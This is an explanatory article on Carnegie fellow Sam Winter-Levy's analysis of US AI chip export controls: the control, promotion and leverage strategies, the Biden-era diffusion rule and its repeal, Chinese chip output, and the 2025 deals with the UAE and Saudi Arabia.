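# Sam Winter-Levy on AI Chip Export Controls and Gulf Data-Center Deals

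## Who is Sam Winter-Levy, and what choices does he see in exporting AI technology?

Sam Winter-Levy is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, who writes about the geopolitics of artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has worked mostly on who the US government should let buy the processors that advanced AI runs on, and what it should ask for in return. US companies dominate the market for these processors, and many other countries want to buy them. Much of his writing concerns the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two wealthy Gulf states that want to become AI powers and that keep close ties with both the United States and China. He and Nikita Lalwani have also written about whether a lead in AI could undo nuclear deterrence.

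Winter-Levy came to AI from journalism and the study of war. He graduated from Oxford with first-class honors in English literature and held a fellowship at Harvard in 2014–15. He was a staff editor at *Foreign Affairs* and a writer at *The Economist* before he began a doctorate in politics at Princeton, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's profile from his student days, *Sam Winter-Levy*. There he studied the strategic costs and benefits of proxy warfare, in which a state fights through armed groups or other states instead of its own troops. The Carnegie Endowment's current staff profile, *Sam Winter-Levy*, shows that he has since finished the doctorate and moved up from fellow to senior fellow in its technology program. He also teaches part-time at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He trained in politics, not computing, and tends to treat chips as something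 states bargain over.

### AI chips and export licenses

An AI chip is a processor, usually designed by Nvidia, that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many calculations at once. Training sets the numbers that make up a model, called its "weights", and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. In November 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly raised $6 billion to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one supercomputer, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that Winter-Levy co-wrote after a research trip to the UAE. He and his co-authors also point out that, unlike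 most sensitive exports, chips can be used remotely. Someone in China can rent time on a chip that is under guard in Abu Dhabi.

The United States controls exports of these chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Its powers extend to products that never enter the United States, including many of the chips, which are made in Taiwan. Foreign-made goods fall under the act if they contain more than a minimal amount of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020, the bureau expanded the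 rule to cover chips that any firm made that way for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip abroad applies to the bureau for a license for that buyer. The bureau has nine days for an initial review and may then send the application to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State, which have thirty days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes up through two interagency committees. The whole process has a ninety-day limit, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, but the time the bureau spends waiting for answers from the applicant doesn't count toward it.

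The standard of review usually determines whether an exporter gets a license. Exporters can expect approval under a presumption of approval, but they are nearly always refused under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. Case-by-case review lies in between, and in January 2026 the bureau moved China-bound sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Approved licenses can also carry conditions. G42, the UAE's leading state-backed AI company, told Winter-Levy and his CSIS co-authors that its licenses involved inspections, record-keeping, security monitoring of the computers and a duty to report any breach to the bureau.

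The present controls began in October 2022, when the bureau required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, citing the risk that they would speed up China's weapons programs and surveillance. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then built versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which brought them under the threshold. A year later the bureau dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on "performance density", roughly how much computing power a chip has per unit of area. After that, the A800 and H800 also needed licenses.

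The same October 2023 package extended the controls to the Gulf. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information on Export Controls Imposed on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the bureau began requiring licenses for exports to more than 40 additional countries where it saw a heightened risk of diversion, meaning that chips or access to them would be passed to a barred user. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were among them. Some sales to the region already required licenses. Reuters had reported that summer on an Nvidia filing about new license requirements for A100 and H100 sales to parts of the Middle East.

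The Gulf states got much milder terms than China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered countries, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China or another state under an American arms embargo. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, explains that officials expanded the controls because they suspected Chinese institutions were getting around them by renting time on restricted chips from foreign cloud providers and by using shell companies to set up data centers in places where the chips could still be bought.

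### The AI Export Dilemma

A license requirement lets Washington refuse exports to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and Winter-Levy's main contribution starts with the question of when it should. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) asked how widely the United States should share its AI technology, a question he thought had received little public attention while officials concentrated on China. He drew on dozens of interviews over three months with companies, academics and policymakers from across American politics, and with foreign officials and analysts in places including Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Bangalore. Such interviews are good for learning which arguments circulate among people close to the decision, but they can't show how many people hold each view. He also leaves many of his sources unnamed, which makes it hard for readers to allow for the sources' interests.

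He sorted what he heard into three strategies: keep the technology among close allies (control), sell it widely (promotion), or trade access for concessions (leverage). The paper calls promotion "diffusion", a term that became confusing once the Biden administration used it in the title of a rule that restricted exports. By May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) were using the terms control, promotion and leverage in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. Winter-Levy calls the groupings "crude" and "stylized". Many people mix them, for example by favoring restrictions on chips while opposing any on software.

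### Control

Under a strategy of control, the United States would seek physical possession of the best AI technology and share it only with a small club of countries. Winter-Levy includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably along with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. India, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would stay outside. Washington would use licenses to restrict chips, large computing clusters and the weights of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and could also limit what Americans may do to help build such systems abroad.

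Winter-Levy finds the clearest case for control in a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI breakthroughs within a few years to shift the global balance of power. National security officials and some influential Republicans in Congress tend to share this view. If Aschenbrenner is right, a data center in the Gulf is a strategic asset under foreign control. The host government could gain physical access to the machines and steal model weights, training data or research insights. Winter-Levy recalls that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–15 and stole sensitive information, and argues that such an operation would be easier on Saudi soil. (The case also shows that being based in the United States is a weak defense by itself.) Chinese spies could also operate more easily in the Gulf than in the United States or its closest allies.

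A host government could also seize the data center. Winter-Levy's precedents include Iran's nationalization of foreign oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. The comparison has limits, since an oil field keeps producing for decades, while chips age quickly and the seller can withhold replacements. But in the scenario he describes, officials seize the site because they think a breakthrough is imminent, so the chips might remain useful for long enough to reach it.

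He also argues that the United States and China already have reason to skimp on safety testing because they fear falling behind. If exports of chips and model weights added one or two more competitors, each country would have even less room for caution, and American regulators would have less influence over how the technology developed.

All of this depends on the United States and its allies being the only good suppliers. That was nearly true in late 2024, when Chinese factories had low yields on advanced chips and couldn't meet demand at home, leaving little to export. Winter-Levy warns that this may not last and that forecasts of Chinese capability are very uncertain. Critics of export controls argue that exclusion will end the advantage sooner, because countries that can't buy American chips will help build an alternative. They can cite Saudi Arabia, which faced chip restrictions, expanded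 its joint ventures with Chinese technology companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese startup Zhipu AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Zhipu develops AI models and a stake in it doesn't supply anyone with chips.

### Promotion

Supporters of promotion want American technology in as many foreign markets as possible, and soon. They favor open models, which anyone can download, and nearly all of them oppose export controls on software, though some accept limited controls on hardware. Winter-Levy names as supporters the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Meta and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the policy researcher Dean W. Ball, and JD Vance, then vice president-elect, who had expressed similar views on open models. Chipmakers were skeptical of wider hardware controls or opposed them outright. Winter-Levy observes that some of this is self-serving, as corporate opposition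 to export controls has always been, but he doesn't think that determines whether the position is right.

The commercial argument for exporting early is that whoever arrives early may keep the market. Changing cloud providers is expensive once a government or company has built its systems on one, and software becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Industry sources told Winter-Levy this was one reason for Microsoft's partnership with G42. The opportunity to move first could be brief, because inference can often run on less advanced chips than training, and China might be able to offer those before it can match the best American hardware. Ball and others add the political argument that AI systems carry values, so the leading exporter will also spread its ideas about speech and privacy.

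In the CSIS study, Microsoft officials claimed that approval of their chip exports would "lock" the UAE into an American ecosystem. Winter-Levy and his co-authors doubted this. Large AI companies have the engineers to switch, Anthropic already used several cloud providers, and G42 was deliberately buying from several chip suppliers so that its customers would not depend on any one of them. If buyers can switch that easily, an early sale secures much less than promoters suppose. The claim that China will fill any gap also looked weak at the time. In January 2025 Winter-Levy reported that Huawei did not appear to have built a single data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Without a serious rival, the United States could wait to sell, which mattered because chips are hard to recover once they reach the wrong buyer.

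The deeper disagreement between the two camps is about how fast AI will change the world. People who favor control often expect breakthroughs to come soon and abruptly, opening a gap between whoever gets there first and everyone else. On that view, delaying a rival by even a few months could be decisive and would justify the lost sales. People who favor promotion often think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which economies and armies take decades to absorb. Winter-Levy cites the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that such technologies have historically shifted power in ways that were "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". On this view, the countries that gain most are those that use the technology across many industries, whether or not they invented it. A few months' head start matters little, and controls shrink the exporter's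 market. For example, Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly limited British firms' customers and ended up helping their competitors.

Assumptions about the speed of AI progress explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. A person might expect very fast progress but oppose controls because they think the controls will leak, or expect slow progress but object to putting sensitive computers in an autocracy with close ties to China. Winter-Levy says only that these assumptions "often" divide the camps. He also predicts that a stark demonstration of a new AI ability would strengthen the case for control.

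### Leverage

Under the strategy of leverage, Washington would use chips as bargaining power, selling them country by country in return for concessions. In the narrow version, those concessions concern AI itself. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted buyers of the largest systems to accept safety and security rules. A country might have to protect model weights against theft, report AI incidents, make data centers check who their customers are, and keep a registry showing that chips are still where they are supposed to be. Smaller systems would generally be exempt.

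Under the broad version, the United States could ask for almost anything in exchange for chips. Buyers could drop Huawei, end military exercises with China, grant the United States bases or overflight rights, or stop arming proxies in civil wars. Winter-Levy guessed that Donald Trump, about to return to office, would gladly trade compute for a deal to normalize relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia. Traditional foreign policy experts like this approach, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the administration's aim as balancing protection of the technology with its adoption abroad. The best argument for the approach is that the United States has bargaining power but is losing it, so Washington should use it before Chinese chip production catches up. G42 was already a precedent, having reportedly sold its Chinese holdings, removed Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft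 as a partner to get Nvidia chips.

But a bargain requires both sides to judge their strength correctly, and Winter-Levy sees the most trouble here. If American officials underrate their position, they hand over a major strategic technology for minor favors. If they overrate it, the buyer walks away, perhaps to China. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for its UAE licenses, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing was using the delays as proof of American arrogance and unreliability. Export terms can also wound a buyer's pride. An industry source told him that fixed allotments of chips for each country would work as a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far Washington trusts each one. The worry seems fair, since one Emirati official had already complained to the CSIS delegation about sharing an export category with the UAE's "crazy neighbors".

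Winter-Levy endorses none of the three camps in *The AI Export Dilemma*. He writes that each strategy has merits, that policymakers can sometimes combine them, and that the choice is ultimately political. He found the most agreement on domestic policy, where nearly all the analysts and companies he spoke to wanted more skilled immigration, more research funding and faster permits for clean energy projects. He observes that the Biden administration had drifted toward leverage but does not say it was right to. A month later, the administration wrote that approach into its AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three groups of chip buyers. Winter-Levy was readier to take a side on the rule, and called much of its conceptual basis "sound".

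## Which countries does he think should get advanced US chips?

Winter-Levy would give allied democracies nearly unrestricted access to US chips, let most other countries buy them within limits, and keep strict controls on China. The AI diffusion rule took roughly this approach, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. Much of his work since then has been about what should replace it.

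### How the diffusion rule worked

The Biden administration published the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Eighteen close allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, still couldn't buy them. Nearly every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, fell into a middle group where the terms depended on how many chips a buyer wanted.

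A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100; a newer GB200 counts as about 2.5.) Larger purchases counted toward a national cap of about 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, which a country could double by signing an agreement with Washington. A local company such as G42 could exceed its country's cap if it met security standards and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. This would have allowed one company up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025) that a company with that many would be about a year behind the frontier.

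Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft could get blanket permission to build across the middle group if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than 25 percent outside the close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 250,000 across the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in a single country such as India. It would have needed at least four middle-group countries to use its full allowance.

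### Four ways to replace it

On May 8, 2025, when repeal looked likely, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favored a revised set of tiers over an American monopoly, repeal with no replacement, and separate deals with each country.

Under a monopoly, the United States would require licenses everywhere, including for sales to allies, and refuse most of them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this would slow down American companies, which need electricity from countries like Australia, Canada and Norway and need foreign data centers to serve foreign customers. They worried more that allies would retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment chip factories depend on, and they restrict its sale to China partly because Washington asks them to. If the two countries dropped those restrictions, Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly.

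Repeal with no replacement would please the industry but would not solve the smuggling problem. After the United States put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected it to move again if controls followed it there. They thought a repeal that restored the 2024 rules, which still required licenses for the Gulf, would be "far from the worst outcome". A repeal that dropped controls on every country outside the arms-embargoed group would also give up Washington's bargaining power.

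They objected to relying on country-by-country deals mostly because the government had too few staff. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 alone had taken months, and they warned that with dozens of countries and thousands of license applications to handle, the government might end up "exporting nothing at all". They still wanted it to bargain hard with a few countries, especially the Gulf states.

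The administration announced the repeal on May 12, three days before the rule was due to take effect, and immediately began making deals with Gulf governments. Even with so few buyers, the first approvals for Saudi and Emirati companies took another six months. The delay only partly supports the warning about staffing, because officials were reportedly also holding out for promised investments.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to loosen most of the tiers. They would have added the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favored group, told other countries that they could earn a place in it, and given India a higher cap. They would also have scrapped the 7 percent limit, which they thought did little for security as long as the overall 25 percent limit and the security standards stayed in place.

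They wanted to tighten one thing, the license-free allowance, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and collect an allowance for each. Thirty shell companies buying 1,700 H100-equivalents apiece would have 51,000 within a year, more than a middle-group country's basic cap for three years. Under their proposed threshold of about 300, reaching that total would take 170 companies, and each extra company would raise the risk of getting caught. But they also proposed doubling the threshold each year for three years to keep up with better chips. It would then reach 2,400, and 22 companies would be enough, fewer than under the allowance they wanted to tighten. By that time, 51,000 H100-equivalents would be a smaller share of what a frontier developer uses.

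### Could China supply everyone else?

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the diffusion rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". The industry's main argument was that countries facing American limits would buy from China instead.

Winter-Levy still argued that China couldn't make enough chips to sell many abroad. The production figures behind this view in 2025 are now out of date. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cited public reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and would make about 300,000 in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. The United States had reportedly agreed to let the UAE alone buy 500,000 chips a year that were more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's first announced deployment of AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

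Later estimates of China's total output vary widely, but none comes close to American levels. *America's AI Exports Program*, a March 2026 report that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists under Winter-Levy's name, estimates that China produced between 200,000 and 805,000 chips in 2025. It compares this with about 11 million from American vendors, a number extrapolated from 2023 sales. *The Compute Coalition*, published by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy in June 2026, puts Chinese production at 1 to 4 percent of the American level in 2025 and forecasts 1 to 2 percent for 2026. The percentage can fall even while Chinese factories make more chips, because American output is growing so fast.

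Exports also looked tiny. Huawei and the Chinese company iFlytek advertise a packaged AI system in nearly 70 foreign countries, but Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Institute for Progress couldn't tell whether anyone abroad had bought one. Each system holds 16 chips, so one sale in each of 70 countries would total only 1,120 chips.

This is a good answer to the claim that China would have filled the Gulf's orders. It applies less to smaller buyers, who mainly need chips for inference. A government that wants a chatbot for its schools, for example, doesn't need a hundred thousand of Nvidia's best processors. In *The Other AI Race* (2025), Winter-Levy and the Stanford researcher Marianne Lu point out that Huawei's chips are good enough to run DeepSeek's models for many routine tasks.

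Critics also argue that controls push China to become self-sufficient. Winter-Levy accepts a version of this, since he and Phillips-Robins warned that shutting out allies would give them a reason to help Chinese chipmakers. Within China, chip controls create customers for Huawei, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. As long as Chinese factories can't meet demand at home, extra demand does little to raise their output. The extra revenue may still help Chinese chipmakers develop better chips. The critics' case will get stronger if Chinese companies learn to make the equipment themselves.

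### Selling and renting chips to China

The tiers that Winter-Levy supports would keep strict controls on sales to China. Phillips-Robins discussed those sales in more detail after President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, but he was writing alone, and his views aren't necessarily Winter-Levy's. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025), he called the decision "strategically baffling" but thought its effects would depend on how many chips were sold. An Institute for Progress estimate he cites suggests that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if it could, cutting the American advantage in installed computing power from over tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. Sales of a couple of hundred thousand would leave the lead mostly intact, and many of them would replace chips that Chinese companies already smuggled in or rented abroad.

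Supporters of the sales see them as a way to hurt Huawei. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the controls, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that they take money from Chinese competitors, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI companies dependent on US technology. According to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, White House officials made a similar case but also expected sales to be too small to help Chinese cloud companies much abroad. But sales that small probably won't take many orders from Huawei either. Phillips-Robins adds that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls and had signaled that it would make companies keep buying from Huawei, using foreign chips only to fill the gaps.

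Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. In May 2025, Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins wanted the Gulf deals to stop Chinese customers from remotely training advanced models on exported chips or using the chips for military or intelligence work, but they opposed a ban on all Chinese access. They argued that the United States benefits when Chinese companies rely on foreign cloud services, and that a ban would further divide the internet. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), leaving cloud access open might give Washington some view of what Chinese companies are doing, bring in sales for American firms, and leave Washington with access it could later threaten to cut off.

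But a rule based on how customers use the chips is difficult to enforce. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concede that American companies have "limited visibility" into what their customers do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) cites a review of thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A cloud provider would struggle to tell such a supplier from an ordinary customer. The letter supports a bill that would let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

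In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its license requirement for chip sales to the UAE, which also removed the limits on Chinese remote use in those licenses, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). But a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

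The November rule is closer to Winter-Levy's position than a complete ban would be, because it allows for small-scale use and for licenses. But it is based on how much computing power Chinese customers receive, while he wanted controls based on what they do with it. Quantity is easier to check, and training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power. However, a large but harmless commercial customer would also need a license, and if officials refuse most applications, the rule could come close to the ban he opposed.

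### Which countries should Washington court?

Lu and Winter-Levy thought that Washington, in promoting American technology abroad, was paying too much attention to a few rich autocracies and too little to countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud providers were already typically charging 20 to 40 percent less than American companies. Alibaba also advertised its Qwen3 models as covering 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 4 covered twelve. Lu and Winter-Levy suspected that some of Alibaba's claim was marketing, but thought the difference showed that Alibaba wanted the customers more than Meta did.

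They recommended cheaper government loans, help for American companies in adapting products to local needs, and modest demands on buyers in return. For example, buyers should secure their data centers and remove Chinese networking equipment from them, but shouldn't have to break with the Chinese economy. They also suggested that American companies respond to each Chinese open model with one at least as good, but think "very hard" before opening up their most advanced systems.

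Part of this plan relies on his and Lu's argument that the first supplier of cloud services may keep a country's business for a long time. Winter-Levy and his CSIS co-authors had earlier doubted Microsoft's similar claim about the UAE. The two views are compatible if the customers differ enough, since a health ministry in a poorer country may not have G42's money and engineers.

The Trump administration launched its AI Exports Program in July 2025, offering financing, faster licenses and diplomatic support for packages of American chips, models and software. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Institute for Progress advised it to favor cloud services run by American companies over chip sales. Cloud services start faster and can grow with demand, and the operator can check who its customers are and cut them off. They wanted the program to spend its limited money in places where China is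 a serious competitor, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. They thought Europe and the Gulf didn't need the money, and neither did India, where American companies were already investing heavily and China wasn't a major rival.

They also warned against judging success by the size of an announcement. Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted it.

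In *The AI Divide*, a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Winter-Levy and the Carnegie scholar Anton Leicht consider how an operator's power to cut off access affects "middle powers" such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which can't build frontier AI on their own. By their figures, the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power. Countries can't stockpile access to an AI model that runs on someone else's computers the way they can stockpile oil or weapons. Data centers at home help only somewhat, since the models need updates and the chips need replacing.

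They describe three ways for a middle power to keep its access. It can align closely with one great power, as the United Kingdom seems to be doing with the United States. It can play the great powers against each other, as Malaysia does. Or it can try to build frontier systems itself, which France says it wants to do, but France lacks the energy, computing power and talent. They advise a middle power to hold on to something the great powers need, whichever option it chooses. Their best example is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines every advanced chip factory uses.

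They conclude that the United States should make it safe for partners to align with it. They recommend that it make binding commitments to lasting access and stop using that access aggressively as leverage. Washington had reportedly suspended a technology deal with the United Kingdom in December 2025 in a dispute over food standards. Winter-Levy had earlier advised bargaining hard with the Gulf states. He seems to want tough terms for autocracies with ties to China and dependable terms for allies, although it is hard to draw that line for a country like India, from which he and Phillips-Robins had also wanted trade and energy concessions.

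### The case for building in democracies

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues ask what would get more data centers built in allied democracies. They modeled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt data center over twelve years in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that the most important difference between countries is time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. They estimate 24 months for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom and 42 for Germany. For a US site worth about $10 billion over its life, they calculated these losses:

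| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubled electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labor don't help a country much. Construction speed can change a country's rank. The United States ranks second, just behind the UAE, but would drop to fifth with a one-year delay, while India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. The policy advice is therefore that governments should shorten permit reviews and the wait for a grid connection before spending money on subsidies.

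The cost of delay depends heavily on the discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives later. The model uses about 6 percent a year. At that rate, delaying $10 billion of value by a year costs about $566 million, close to the model's figure. A company that pays more for its capital would lose more.

One weakness in the comparison between countries is that the model assumes a data center earns the same revenue everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, which is more than the site loses from a one-year delay. They found that cloud prices in most of the countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. Strong local demand could therefore outweigh a slow grid, so the model is better at showing the cost of delay than at ranking countries.

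The model ranks the UAE first, so it doesn't support the claim that democracies should host the chips, either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make that case on political grounds. They expect the countries that host computing power to have more say over how people use AI. They think authoritarian governments would use AI for repression and would be more likely to hide dangerous failures. They want democracies to build a larger share of the world's computing power, not the whole world to build faster.

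They therefore return to tiers, suggesting that export rules could again give allies better access to chips, this time perhaps on terms that Washington negotiates with those allies instead of imposing. That might avoid complaints like those from India and Israel in 2025. But it would take a lot of diplomacy from the State and Commerce Departments, which Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins had thought too short of staff to bargain with dozens of countries at once.

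## What did he make of the Gulf data-center deals, and what has happened since?

Winter-Levy was willing to let the Gulf buy a limited number of chips, mainly for data centers that American companies would run. President Trump's May 2025 deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia were much larger. The chips arrived slowly, and in March 2026 Iranian attacks knocked Amazon data centers in the region offline. That July, the Commerce Department let G42 buy advanced chips without a license, at least until April 2027.

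### The Gulf before the deals

Winter-Levy's *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, a 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, opens at an AI summit in Riyadh that September, where American and Chinese companies were pitching to the same Saudi officials. Saudi Arabia and the UAE wanted an industry to replace oil, and American AI companies wanted Gulf money and energy. Some officials in Washington thought that offering computing power could draw both states away from China and strengthen a coalition against Iran.

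The following month he joined the trip to the UAE that led to the CSIS study. The Emirati government paid for some delegates' travel and lodging, and its embassy helped arrange meetings, but the government had no say over the study's text. The delegation wanted to understand the UAE's AI strategy, its position between the United States and China, and Microsoft's April 2024 agreement to invest $1.5 billion in G42. Under the agreement, G42 runs its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. G42 and its data-center company, Khazna, were also building three sites for Microsoft in the UAE, with room for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100 chips. The deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

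The three Microsoft sites would draw 160 megawatts, but G42 had much bigger plans. Its executives told the delegation they could build about five gigawatts in the UAE, roughly thirty times as much.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors doubted that G42 had really cut ties with China. The company said it had sold its Chinese holdings, but Bloomberg reported that the holdings went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42 and oversees Lunate. The state telecom company e&, which owned 40 percent of Khazna in 2021, was still working with Huawei. China did not complain publicly when G42 threw out Huawei equipment, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors thought this might point to a quiet understanding. That is weak evidence, since a G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost its value.

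The delegation toured one of the Microsoft sites, where security looked normal for an American commercial data center. But companies design such security mostly to protect privacy and stop criminals, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors weren't sure it would stop a state like China. They concluded that Washington could support the Microsoft projects while remaining wary of G42's larger plans.

### The case against large sales

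In May 2025, shortly before Trump's trip to the Gulf, his administration was considering exports of hundreds of thousands of chips or more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the chips were worth more than the Gulf seemed to be offering.

They worried first about China. China is the UAE's largest trading partner outside oil, and the two countries' air forces had trained together in Xinjiang. They thought Saudi Arabia might be an even less reliable partner, because its biggest oil customer is China and it needs Russia's help to keep oil prices high. American technology could leak to China through either country, or Chinese users could gain access to American AI systems there. Both Gulf governments had also spied on American citizens, and more computing power would improve their surveillance and hacking. It could also weaken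 Israel's military advantage in the region, which the United States has long promised to preserve.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also thought the sales would hurt American AI companies, which were already trying to buy every chip they could find. This objection is weaker when an American company runs the Gulf site, because that company still gets to use the chips. They responded that cheap Gulf energy and capital would then pressure every competitor to build there too, and an industry the administration had promised to build at home would move abroad.

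Supporters of the deals said that American companies needed the Gulf's electricity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called concerns about a power shortage "overblown", saying that faster permits would free up sites at home and that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway had energy to spare. Winter-Levy had been more concerned four months earlier, when the CSIS study warned that energy bottlenecks could effectively cap American AI development. The study's figures also suggest that the Gulf can supply only so much power. The consultancy PwC expected the UAE to have about 5.4 gigawatts of spare generating capacity in 2030, and the AI campus that the UAE announced during Trump's visit would need nearly all of it at its full size of five gigawatts.

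Finally, they argued that the United States had spent half a century trying to escape its dependence on Middle Eastern oil and would now acquire a similar dependence in AI. The comparison works only in part, because an American company with its main computers in Abu Dhabi would depend on the Emirati government, which would itself depend on Washington. By their own estimate, AI chips last three to five years, so a Gulf data center needs a steady supply of American replacements.

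The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, shared a Foreign Policy article that takes the opposite view, arguing that both Gulf states clearly prefer American technology and that China will quickly fill the gap if the United States turns them away out of suspicion or because they are autocracies. In 2025 China couldn't have filled orders of this size, since its factories couldn't meet demand at home. The argument is stronger as a warning about the 2030s, when Chinese companies may have more chips to sell and Gulf officials may remember a refusal.

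Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would still have let American companies build some data centers in the Gulf with local partners such as G42, but not their largest and most advanced ones. Emirati companies could have bought enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would have had to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, pass their own export control laws, keep American and Chinese equipment apart, and let American officials check how the chips were being used.

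### Four tests for a deal

On May 16, while Trump was still in Abu Dhabi, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed four things to look at in any deal: how many chips it covered, who would get them, what security measures came with them, and what the United States received in return.

They thought that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. That many chips could still be put to some worrying uses, such as simulating nuclear weapons, which the American government's El Capitan supercomputer does with 44,000 chips. But they thought it impractical to restrict chips at that level when so many people can rent as much computing power remotely. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on course to build frontier data centers. More than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the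 world.

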